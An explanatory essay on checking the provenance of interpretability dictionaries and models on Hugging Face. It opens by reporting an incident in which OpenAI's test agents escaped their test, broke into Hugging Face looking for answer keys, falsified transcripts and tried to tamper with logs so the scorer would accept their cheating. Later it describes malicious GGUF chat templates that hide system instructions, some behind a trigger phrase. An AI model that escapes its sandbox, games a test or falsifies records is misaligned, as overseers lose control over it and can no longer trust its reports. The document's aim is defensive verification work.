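The agents that broke out of OpenAI's security test in July 2026 then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face believes they had inferred that it might host the solutions. The company's technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives exact times for the first and last actions the company recovered. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary from August, adds when the agents entered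 the production systems and when Hugging Face corrected its account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9, 02:28 UTC | first action that Hugging Face recovered |
| July 11 | the agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13, 14:14 UTC | last recovered action; Hugging Face cuts off access that day |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |
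| July 30 | Hugging Face corrects the timeline |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test's challenges and solutions. Hugging Face first called these datasets answer keys but withdrew that wording on July 30.

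According to the August commentary, the agents also reached an internal database, several production clusters, a small set of source-code repositories and a store of 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations aimed at credentials and cluster keys.

The intruders also obtained write permissions, which matter most for the integrity of hosted files. *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by the security company Delinea, describes this as write access to internal repositories and reports that it led to no change that shipped. Internal code is separate from the public repositories that hold models and dictionaries, but an intruder who changed the code that delivers files could alter what users receive without changing the stored copies.

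### What "no evidence of tampering" rests on

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are web applications that users host on the site). The company published this three days after it cut off the agents, while it was still assessing whether they had accessed customer data. It made a stronger claim about its own software, reporting that its container images and published packages had been "verified clean." The July 27 timeline was also firmer about public files, stating that no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected apart from the five datasets.

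The strength of a "no evidence" finding depends on how thorough the search was. Hugging Face used its own platform logs, including those from the machines that process datasets, and logs that the agents had left on an outside computer they were using as a base. By matching the two, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions. That count includes only the actions it could recover, and it deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted commands. The finding that the agents wrote nothing to the database likewise covers only the machines that Hugging Face examined.

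The agents' own logs may not be fully reliable. The agents had administrator rights on the outside computer, and METR found that they had falsified parts of some transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing METR and Redwood's findings, adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. That happened in OpenAI's test, and Hugging Face has not reported any tampering with its platform logs. An action missing from the agents' logs could therefore still appear in Hugging Face's.

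The August reports provide less independent support than their number suggests. OpenAI's technical report says that the security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used OpenAI's records, on OpenAI's premises, to study how the agents behaved and worked together. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. That period includes the whole intrusion, but their study covered the agents' behavior and was not an audit of the files on Hugging Face.

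Even so, it is unlikely that the agents changed a public model or dictionary. They were looking for test solutions, and altering a dictionary would not have helped them find any. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Most of their actions also failed. But this reassurance depends partly on the agents' goal, and the same access would be much more worrying in the hands of someone who wanted to corrupt research.

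### What a hash recorded before July could have shown

An outsider with the right records could have checked a particular file for changes without relying on any logs. Suppose a researcher downloaded a dictionary in June and recorded its SHA-256 hash. If a copy downloaded in August has the same hash, the two copies are identical, even if Hugging Face's logs are incomplete or the agents altered them. A researcher who didn't record a hash but kept the June copy can compute its hash now.

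The earlier hash has to come from somewhere other than Hugging Face. The site displays checksums for large files, but an intruder who could replace a file might also be able to change the displayed checksum. A last-modified date from before July is weak evidence that a file is unchanged, for the same reason.

The June and August copies of a file would match even if the agents had replaced it on July 11 and restored it on July 13, so anyone who downloaded it in between would need to check that copy. A mismatch would not prove tampering, since owners often update their files. The researcher would have to look for a recorded update and ask the owner to confirm it.

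Many researchers could pool their old hashes, but this would work better against widespread damage than against sabotage of one file. If an intruder had altered a fraction $p$ of all repositories, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen ones would all match their old hashes is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.006$ and $n = 500$, this is about 5%. If 500 random repositories all matched, researchers could be fairly confident that the intruder had altered fewer than 0.6% of them. But if the intruder had altered just one of the site's roughly 3.27 million model repositories, a random sample of 500 would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of including it. Researchers who depend on a dictionary therefore need an old hash of that file. For widely used dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, somebody probably still has a copy from before July.

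### Two models that changed days after release

In November a security researcher documented malicious changes that an account had made to its own public files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that Malspark, an open-source security project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26 and found five malicious ones. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day, though the number of people affected could be lower because one person can download a file several times. All five were language models in GGUF, a format that many people use to run models on their own computers.

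An account called Mir2k owned two of the five models and uploaded them on November 22 and 24, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Each file contained a hidden Windows program that would let an attacker control the user's computer. On November 26 Mir2k rewrote the chat template in both files so that the models would show users a command that started the program. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) lists 1,488 downloads for one model and 458 for the other, together about 80% of the total for all five.

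People who downloaded the model on November 25 therefore got different files from people who downloaded it under the same name on November 27. The same thing happened when EleutherAI overwrote Pythia, but it announced the change and kept the old models available.

A hash of the earlier file would have revealed the change, because a GGUF file contains its chat template. But it would not have shown that the earlier file was safe, because that file already contained the hidden program. A user who had pinned the first version would have kept a malicious file.

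The attack's hidden program was in a part of the file that software for running models never reads, so it had no effect on the model's activations. The new chat template changed what the model read by adding a system message about how to begin every answer, which users couldn't see in the chat window. A researcher who recorded activations from the later version could have been studying a model's response to a hidden instruction without knowing it. If that instruction had triggered a deception probe, the researcher might have attributed the result to the model itself.

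Checking only the weights would miss this, because a new template leaves them unchanged. Düzgün notes that models in other common formats usually keep the template in a separate file, so the identity record needs a hash of that file too.

The other three malicious models came from a second account, timdedid. Their templates added a hidden instruction only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase ("What is", according to ThreatRoundup). A known-answer test whose inputs lacked that phrase would have missed the instruction. Most sets of ordinary questions would include a phrase this common, but an attacker could choose a rarer one.

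By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one timdedid file was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German article, reports that the copy's Ollama page showed 173 downloads. To identify the copy, KIberblick requested only the manifest, a short list of the model's files and their hashes, and found in it the SHA-256 value that Malspark had published for the malicious file. If Hugging Face removed a dictionary, the same check would let a researcher confirm that a copy on another site is genuine.

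### Impostor repositories

Attackers can also put a malicious file under a name that resembles a trusted one. In late October the security company Pluto Security published an analysis of 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. Antipov (2026) reports the findings for a Russian news site in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from China, and together had more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model and installed software that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.

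Hugging Face's automatic scans did not catch the malicious code. After the company removed the first group of accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face had blocked the most popular repository by the time Antipov's article came out, but a copy under another account was still available. Pluto Security cautioned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers.

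High download counts don't show that a repository is genuine. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository, discovered in May, that imitated a real OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. The imitation had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

Hashes and pinned versions don't help someone who starts from the wrong repository. The impostor's file matches the hash in the impostor's repository, and a user who pins the commit gets the same malicious file every time. The user first has to find out which account belongs to the maker. A link from the maker's own website or paper is usually better evidence than a search result on Hugging Face.

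Loading a dictionary through SAELens should reduce the risk of a mistyped or imitated repository name, because the user selects a release already listed in the library. The risk is greater for unlisted dictionaries. Interpretability researchers often share copies of each other's files, which adds to the risk because an unfamiliar account could belong to a colleague or an impostor.

### How common these attacks are and what they target

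Malspark's five repositories amount to about one in 650,000, but this understates how common malicious repositories are. Malspark reported only malicious GGUF files, so its count leaves out attacks like the Qwen2 impostors, which relied on Python code that came with the supposed model. Two days before Malspark's scan, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories in that case the same day. Hugging Face removes many malicious repositories once someone reports them, so a scan on a single day misses those already removed. Even counting all of these, malicious repositories are a tiny fraction of what the site hosts.

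The attackers mostly wanted control of computers, credentials or money. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet in the Qwen2 campaign had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. None of the reports on these attacks lists a dictionary, a probe or a table of feature labels among the malicious files. The attackers used language models, or repositories disguised as AI models, which attract far more downloads than dictionaries do.

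Attackers could still use an interpretability artifact as bait, because the people who download one often have powerful servers and access to private models. Their target would then be the researcher's computer, and any damage to a scientific conclusion would probably be a side effect.

An attacker who wanted to alter a safety conclusion would have to make a less obvious change, such as swapping a deception feature with another feature in the dictionary and leaving the label table alone. As with labels shifted by one row, the usual scores would stay the same, but checking the file against a hash of the original would reveal the swap.

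There is currently little to gain from such an attack. That could change if companies or regulators began using public dictionaries to decide whether a model is safe to release, since a developer with a failing model would then have a motive to tamper with them. For now, researchers are much more likely to be misled by an honest mistake, such as a wrong layer or a bad label, than by sabotage.

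## Checking one downloaded dictionary, from file to safety claim

The hypothetical researcher who found "no sign of deception" in Gemma 3 4B used a dictionary that anyone can download, so a second researcher can check the claim, starting with the file. The dictionary is in the "layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium" folder of Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* repository. Google generally recommends larger dictionaries, with 64,000 or 256,000 features, but this smaller one is easier to check by hand.

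A shorter description would be ambiguous. For layer 17 of the chat model, McDougall and colleagues list up to five residual-stream dictionaries with 16,000 features and different target L0s, and up to five more for the base model. For one combination of size and L0, they also released versions trained from other random seeds. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 activations per token, so each of these files would take up about 336 MB at four bytes per number, and a reader couldn't tell them apart by size.

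### Pinning the commit

The quick-start example for SAELens names a release and a dictionary but no revision, so the user gets whatever is currently on the repository's main branch, which can change. For example, Google released and later deleted several folders named "canonical" in *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, a repository from the first Gemma Scope. SAELens still accepts "canonical" as a name for the default dictionaries, presumably because SAELens has its own list that maps the name to another path. Pinning the repository doesn't pin that list, which is another reason to record the SAELens version.

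The commit has to come from the repository that holds the dictionary. The landing page that McDougall and colleagues maintain for the whole suite has a commit beginning dfb54a8, but that repository contains about 6 kB of text and no dictionaries.

It is also safer to record all 40 characters of a commit identifier. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) has a good table of the repository, precision, commit and download date for each of 15 models, but it shortens the commit identifiers to seven characters. There are only $16^7$, or about 268 million, possible values of that length, so somebody with write access could generate commits until one had the same abbreviation.

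Pinning two files doesn't establish how they are related. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes, lists revisions for its models and supplies the full hashes separately. It also compares a 16-bit model with a 4-bit one and records the 4-bit model's file hashes. The researchers could not verify that the 4-bit model came from the same weights as the 16-bit one, so they don't attribute the differences to compression alone.

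*LLM Code Smells* (2026) classifies a missing model version as a software defect because a provider can change the weights, prompts or safety filters behind a name. Pinning a download to a commit guards against such changes, but not against an impostor's repository or a dictionary that was already wrong when its maker uploaded it.

### Comparing the hash through a second channel

On Hugging Face, a commit contains a short pointer in place of a large weights file. The pointer includes the file's SHA-256 value, which the site also displays. For example, the page for zsquaredz's *crv-8b-instruct-transcoders / layer_17.safetensors* shows a 135-byte pointer to a 2.15 GB file. It also shows a "Xet hash", which belongs to Hugging Face's storage system and won't match the output of an ordinary SHA-256 program.

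The researcher should compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with a hash from outside Hugging Face, where an intruder like the one in July 2026 could not have changed it. Google's model card doesn't list any hashes, so the best outside source is probably a colleague who downloaded the dictionary earlier or a paper that printed its hash. The configuration file needs its own hash, because a change to it would not change the weights' hash.

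A match rules out corruption in transit and later replacement. But if both researchers downloaded the same faulty file, their hashes match perfectly.

### Verifying a signature

A hash doesn't show who approved a file. To show this, the maker can sign the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list. It saves the signature as a separate file, so the weights don't change. One signature can therefore cover a dictionary's weights, configuration and label table, and replacing any of them would make verification fail.

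The maker can sign the files with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a free service that avoids long-lived keys. With Sigstore, the maker logs in through an identity provider, for example with a company account, and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. The signing program uses the key to sign the files, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log. The person checking the signature has to specify whose identity to expect, because otherwise an impostor's valid signature would also pass.

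IBM signs its Granite models this way but still calls the feature experimental. In its instructions, IBM gives the expected identity and warns users not to add or change any files before verifying. It also tells them to install version 1.0.1 of the signing software, but the command it provides installs 1.1.1. Nvidia signs each model version in its own catalog, NGC. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's data science site, that signs models automatically when their makers upload them.

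Hugging Face offers something more limited. According to its *Signing commits with GPG*, users can sign commits with GPG, an older encryption tool, and the site then marks them "Verified." Signing is useful because git, the version-control system behind the site, lets people put someone else's name on a commit. But the badge is hard to check independently because, according to a reply in *Location of Public GPG Keys*, Hugging Face didn't publish users' public keys. The badge also appears on routine uploads made with Hugging Face's own software, including the one by zsquaredz. Hugging Face probably signs those itself, in which case the badge shows only which account uploaded the file.

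No maker of dictionaries appears to use the OpenSSF format. Google helped create the format, but its card for this dictionary has no instructions for verifying a signature. Google (2025) listed signing datasets and other machine-learning files as a future goal, but the existing software could already sign a folder containing a dictionary.

A malicious file can have a valid signature. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. The first malicious versions came from the project's own release system and had valid attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from. The attackers uploaded later versions with a stolen token and without attestations. That difference helped investigators reconstruct the attack, but checking attestations would not have protected anyone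 who installed the first versions.

The same risk applies to a newer way of publishing on Hugging Face. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), automated systems have been able to publish without a stored password or token. This leaves no token to steal, but an attacker who takes over the automated system can still publish under the maker's name.

Signatures also depend on public-key cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in common use today. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published two signature standards designed to resist such attacks, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205.

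Signatures are still worth checking, but the threat from quantum computers is a good reason to publish hashes as well. A SHA-256 hash printed in a paper doesn't rely on anyone's private key, and the maker can re-sign the same file later with a post-quantum algorithm.

### Matching the conditions of use

After identifying the right file, a checker also needs to give the dictionary the right activations. These come from the residual stream after block 17, counting from 0, and need no scaling. A checker looking for these details on Neuronpedia will find the file's path, but also the message "No Configuration Found."

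Users can also get the wrong dictionary from Neuronpedia. Its *gemma-3-4b · 17-gemmascope-2-res-16k* page is for the base model, but the chat model's dictionary is also called "17-gemmascope-2-res-16k". Only the model name and two letters in the file path ("pt" or "it") distinguish them. Because Google made the chat dictionaries by training the base ones further, many feature numbers may have similar meanings in both, which would make a mix-up less harmful but harder to notice.

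Text length needs checking too, given what happened to the GPT-2 dictionaries on longer texts. McDougall and colleagues computed their scores on 1,024-token passages of ordinary text, not chats, unless they note otherwise. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a long conversation with an AI agent. The researcher can check whether the reconstruction error rises at later positions in a few real transcripts.

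Researchers can't assume that a model will work at one numerical precision because it works at a higher and a lower one. An in-progress master's thesis by elrashid, in *gate-gemma-3-4b-it-l17*, uses a different dictionary for the same model and layer to detect harmful prompts. The detector worked about as well on a 4-bit version of the model as on a 16-bit one, but at 8 bits the model produced "word-salad" in one test.

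A maker can prevent many of these mistakes by storing the conditions with the artifact. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* (Liu and Han, 2026) does this for a different tool that breaks activations into components. Its configuration file gives the exact model and dataset revisions, the hook point, the layer numbering, the scaling, the text length and the treatment of the start token. The file links to a set of rules on a main branch, which could change, but it also includes the SHA-256 hash of the rules used, so a reader can check whether the linked file is still the same.

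### Running a known-answer test

The researcher may still have misread one of these conditions. A known-answer test can reveal the mistake if the reference results come from a working setup.

Neuronpedia publishes reference losses for an older dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The model's loss is 2.94 on its own, 3.05 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 12.44 with the activations removed. Anyone with the same texts could try to reproduce these numbers. But reordering the features doesn't change the loss, so testing a claim about particular features requires reference values for those features.

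A useful test could have about 20 texts, some short and some as long as the transcripts under study, including several that should activate each feature in the claim. Those activating texts are essential for a claim of "no sign of deception," because if the deception features are zero on every text, the test would pass even if the features could never activate.

The test works best in two stages. In the first, the researcher runs stored activations through the dictionary and compares the feature strengths with the expected values. These should match almost exactly because the model isn't involved, so a mismatch suggests a problem with the file or the loading code. In the second stage, the researcher runs the texts through the model. If only this stage fails, the cause is more likely the model version, chat template, hook point or precision.

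The second stage needs a looser tolerance because different hardware and software round numbers differently. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect in a small Qwen model. Across precisions and computing methods, feature readings typically drifted by 2.1%, and by more than 6.5% in 5% of cases. A tolerance of 1% would therefore reject many correct setups.

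It is better to compare a feature's value before the threshold than its final strength. With $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for feature $i$'s encoder weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, a reasonable starting rule is

$$|z_i - z_i^{\text{ref}}| \le 0.1\,|z_i^{\text{ref}}| + 0.05$$

Suppose the threshold is 1.5, the reference value is 1.52 and the new value is 1.49. The values before the threshold differ by only 0.03, well within the allowed 0.20, although the final strengths of 1.52 and zero would suggest a total failure. If the reference value is instead 2.0 and activations at half the proper scale give 0.5, the difference is 1.5, far more than the allowed 0.25.

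The tolerance also needs testing. The researcher can read block 16 in place of block 17 and confirm that the test fails. Neighboring blocks have similar outputs, so a loose tolerance could let the wrong block pass. If that happens, the test needs a stricter tolerance or more features.

A known-answer test would catch a reordered dictionary, the wrong chat template and most scaling errors. It can't detect errors in the label table, which it doesn't use, or a fault that was also present when somebody recorded the reference values.

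### Hashing the labels and checking a sample

The label table needs a hash because Neuronpedia can add or change labels while the dictionary stays the same. The researcher should first put the table in a standard form, such as one line per feature in numerical order, with the label, the model that generated it and the name of the prompt. Otherwise two copies of the same labels could have different hashes because their order or spacing differs.

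Neuronpedia's feature pages for this dictionary draw on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. This is about 26 times as much text as for the older Gemma 2 2B dictionary, which should help with rare features. Some features, such as feature 2409, still have no label.

A hash doesn't show whether the labels are right, so the researcher also needs to check some of them against the features' behavior. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the probability that $n$ random checks find no wrong labels is about $(1-p)^n$.

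To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the researcher needs $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Share of labels that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the checker recognizes every wrong label. If the checker notices only 80% of them, a 1% error rate looks like 0.8%, and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 373.

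Anyone checking the labels will probably find errors in the first few, since only 23 of the 200 Gemma Scope 2 labels that Meng and colleagues examined were accurate. If this dictionary's labels are similar, someone who checks two has about a 99% chance of finding at least one bad label. The sample is then more useful for estimating how many labels are bad than for showing that none are.

A sample can also reveal a table shifted by one row, but poor labels make the shift harder to see. The researcher can look at features with clear, specific behavior and check whether each label better fits the feature in the row above or below.

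### The features a claim depends on

Even a large random sample says little about a claim that depends on five features. If the researcher checks 300 of the 16,384 labels, the chance that the sample includes any of those five is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{300}{16{,}384}\right)^5 \approx 9\%$$

So there is a 91% chance that the sample misses all of them.

The five are also more likely to have wrong labels than the average feature, because the researcher found them by searching the labels. Suppose the dictionary has four features correctly labeled as responding to deception and eight wrongly labeled that way. Those eight errors affect only 0.05% of the table, but they make up two-thirds of the 12 features returned by a search for "deception".

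The researcher should check all five features directly, testing each on new deceptive texts to see whether it activates and on honest texts about similar subjects to see whether it stays inactive. If a feature activates on all of 29 new deceptive texts, the same sampling formula gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of texts like those. The texts have to resemble the behavior in the claim. For example, stories about betrayal wouldn't test whether a feature responds when the model itself lies.

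Some projects depend on even fewer features. *MedGemma Circuit Tools*, a set of files for studying a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, cites earlier work with Gemma Scope 2 that identified feature 3818 at layer 17 as a "clinical query register gate." The project used this finding to choose the layer for its new artifact. An error about that one feature would undermine the choice even if every other label were right. The new artifact numbers its 20,480 features separately, so its feature 3818 is unrelated to the one in Gemma Scope 2.

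### Putting the record in one string

Most papers would not have room for all these details in the main text. Machine translation researchers faced a similar problem with BLEU, a score that compares a translation with human ones by counting matching word sequences. The score depends on how the program splits text into words and treats capital letters, and papers often left out these settings. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post found that common settings could change a score by as much as 1.8 points, more than many of the improvements papers reported.

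Post released a program called sacreBLEU that handles these steps in a standard way and prints a short description with each score, such as:

`BLEU+case.mixed+numrefs.1+smooth.exp+tok.13a+version.1.4.14`

The string means that the program kept capital letters, used one human translation, and applied a particular smoothing method and word-splitting rule. Researchers copy the string into a footnote or table caption. This became a norm in the field partly because it takes almost no effort and nobody has to decide which settings to mention.

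A similar string for the invented claim could look like this, with capitalized words standing for values the researcher would fill in:

```
SAE+model.gemma-3-4b-it@COMMIT+template.SHA256+start.excluded
+precision.bf16-fp32+hook.resid_post.17.zero-based+scale.none
+dict.gemma-scope-2-4b-it@COMMIT
+path.resid_post/layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium
+config.SHA256+weights.SHA256+features.I,J,K
+labels.neuronpedia.DATE.SHA256+cutoff.VALUE+maxlen.TOKENS
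+code.saelens.VERSION+test.SHA256.pass
```

The last entry identifies the known-answer test and gives its result. Full hashes would make the string very long, so a paper could print the first 12 characters of each and put the rest in a supplementary file.

Researchers are more likely to adopt this if software writes the string for them. SAELens is a good candidate because it already returns a dictionary's configuration when it loads the weights. It would need to add the hashes and commits, and the researcher would supply the details of the model and the labels.

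### Archives and provenance records

An exact record is of little use if the files disappear. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that even a model with public weights can change or become inaccessible. To guard against this, a researcher can deposit a copy of the files in a research archive that assigns a DOI, a permanent, citable identifier. Zenodo, for example, gives each version of a deposit its own DOI. Google's license for Gemma Scope 2 allows anyone to redistribute the dictionaries with credit, so the researcher doesn't have to wait for Google to archive them.

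Hugging Face also lets owners assign DOIs to their models, but few do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that models with DOIs had 29 times as many downloads as those without, possibly just because people tend to assign DOIs to models that are already popular. A DOI identifies a record but doesn't let the reader test the file, so it doesn't replace a hash.

The nonprofit archive Software Heritage stores public source code and gives it identifiers computed from its contents. Citing the analysis script's identifier would let readers find the exact code even if the researcher later deleted the original repository.

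A claim about five features needs only a tiny part of the dictionary. In a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, a feature's strength depends on its own 2,560 encoder weights, one bias and one threshold. For five features that is

$$5 \times (2{,}560 + 2) = 12{,}810 \text{ numbers}$$

or about 51 kB at four bytes each. A paper could easily include them as a supplement. Anyone with the model could then repeat the readings even if every copy of the full dictionary were gone.

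Archiving a file preserves it but doesn't record how it was made. SLSA, a software industry framework, includes a signed provenance record that names the source repository, commit and automated process behind a file. For a dictionary, the equivalent would cover the training code, model revision, dataset and random seed. This would help someone trace a fault in the training data. Adoption may be slow. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles were complex implementation and unclear communication.

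An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. If safety evaluations had such lists, and the lists included the dictionaries used, people could quickly find every evaluation affected by a faulty dictionary. OpenSSF plans to support generating these lists for signed models.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to check that it hasn't changed, and signing revisions with quantum-resistant signatures. The guidance covers data used to train and operate AI systems, but the same steps make sense for a label table or an activation database.

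### Checking a model that somebody else runs

None of these checks can identify a model behind a hosted service, because the user never receives its weights. A provider could advertise a large model and answer with a cheaper one. Users of Reflection 70B's private service raised a similar suspicion. Liu's paper, from April 2026, proposes using a public dictionary to detect this:

1. While answering, the provider encodes the model's activations at a published layer and keeps the 32 strongest features for each token.
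2. It hashes each token's list, then hashes the results together in pairs until only one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree.
3. It sends that final value with the answer, before it knows which tokens the user will check.
4. The user picks random tokens, and the provider reveals their features along with the hashes needed to confirm that they belong to the tree.
5. The user compares the features with reference readings from the advertised model and rejects the session if they differ too much.

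Sending the value first matters because otherwise the provider could answer with the cheap model and run the advertised one only for the tokens the user asks about. Liu tested this attack on an earlier scheme that didn't require sending the value first, and it worked in all 11 cases.

The new method detected all 17 substitutes in the study, including models that Liu trained to imitate the features of the advertised model. The closest imitation of Qwen3-1.7B scored 4.19, above the rejection threshold of 1.509. None of 112 readings from the genuine model exceeded the threshold, which, by the same calculation as for the labels, is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.6%. The extra computation added at most 2.1% to the running time when the provider handled 32 requests at once, but 18.5% when it handled one at a time. The data sent with each request totaled 224 bytes.

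These results are promising for small models. Liu tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters and measured the overhead on only one system. The evidence is also statistical, so a provider with more computing power or a fully retrained substitute might escape detection. A dishonest provider could run the advertised model alongside the cheaper one to produce the right features, although in Liu's test this took about as long as serving the advertised model alone.

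The method also requires a public dictionary for the model, which the leading laboratories don't provide for their most capable models. Like other uses of dictionaries, it depends on the user and provider agreeing on exactly which file they are using. Liu's scheme includes the dictionary's release in each hashed record, but adding the SHA-256 hash of its weights would be safer.

### Whether the checks are worth the time

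Some of these checks would slow researchers down. At two minutes per label, checking 300 labels takes ten hours, and writing good test texts for five features could take another day. But software can pin a commit and hash a 336 MB file in seconds, and a known-answer test is quick to rerun once somebody has written it. Makers could publish one with each dictionary so that other researchers don't have to write their own.

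The amount of checking should depend on how people will use the result. Someone exploring a dictionary for ideas needs to record little more than the commit and the hash, so they can return to an interesting finding later. A few days of checking is justified before a company cites five features as evidence that a model is safe to release. If time is short, testing those five features is more useful than checking 300 random labels.

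Another objection is that a researcher who pins a faulty dictionary by its hash will keep using it after the maker releases a corrected version. Someone who always downloads the latest version gets the correction automatically. This is a real disadvantage of pinning, but automatic updates are worse because they can change a result without the researcher knowing why, and readers of an older paper can't tell whether it used the faulty version.

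The researcher can avoid most of the problem by checking for newer commits and reported faults before publishing. If a corrected version exists, they should rerun the analysis on it and report both results, with the hash of the version used for each. Makers can list the hashes of faulty versions when they announce a correction, so that readers can search for the papers that used them.
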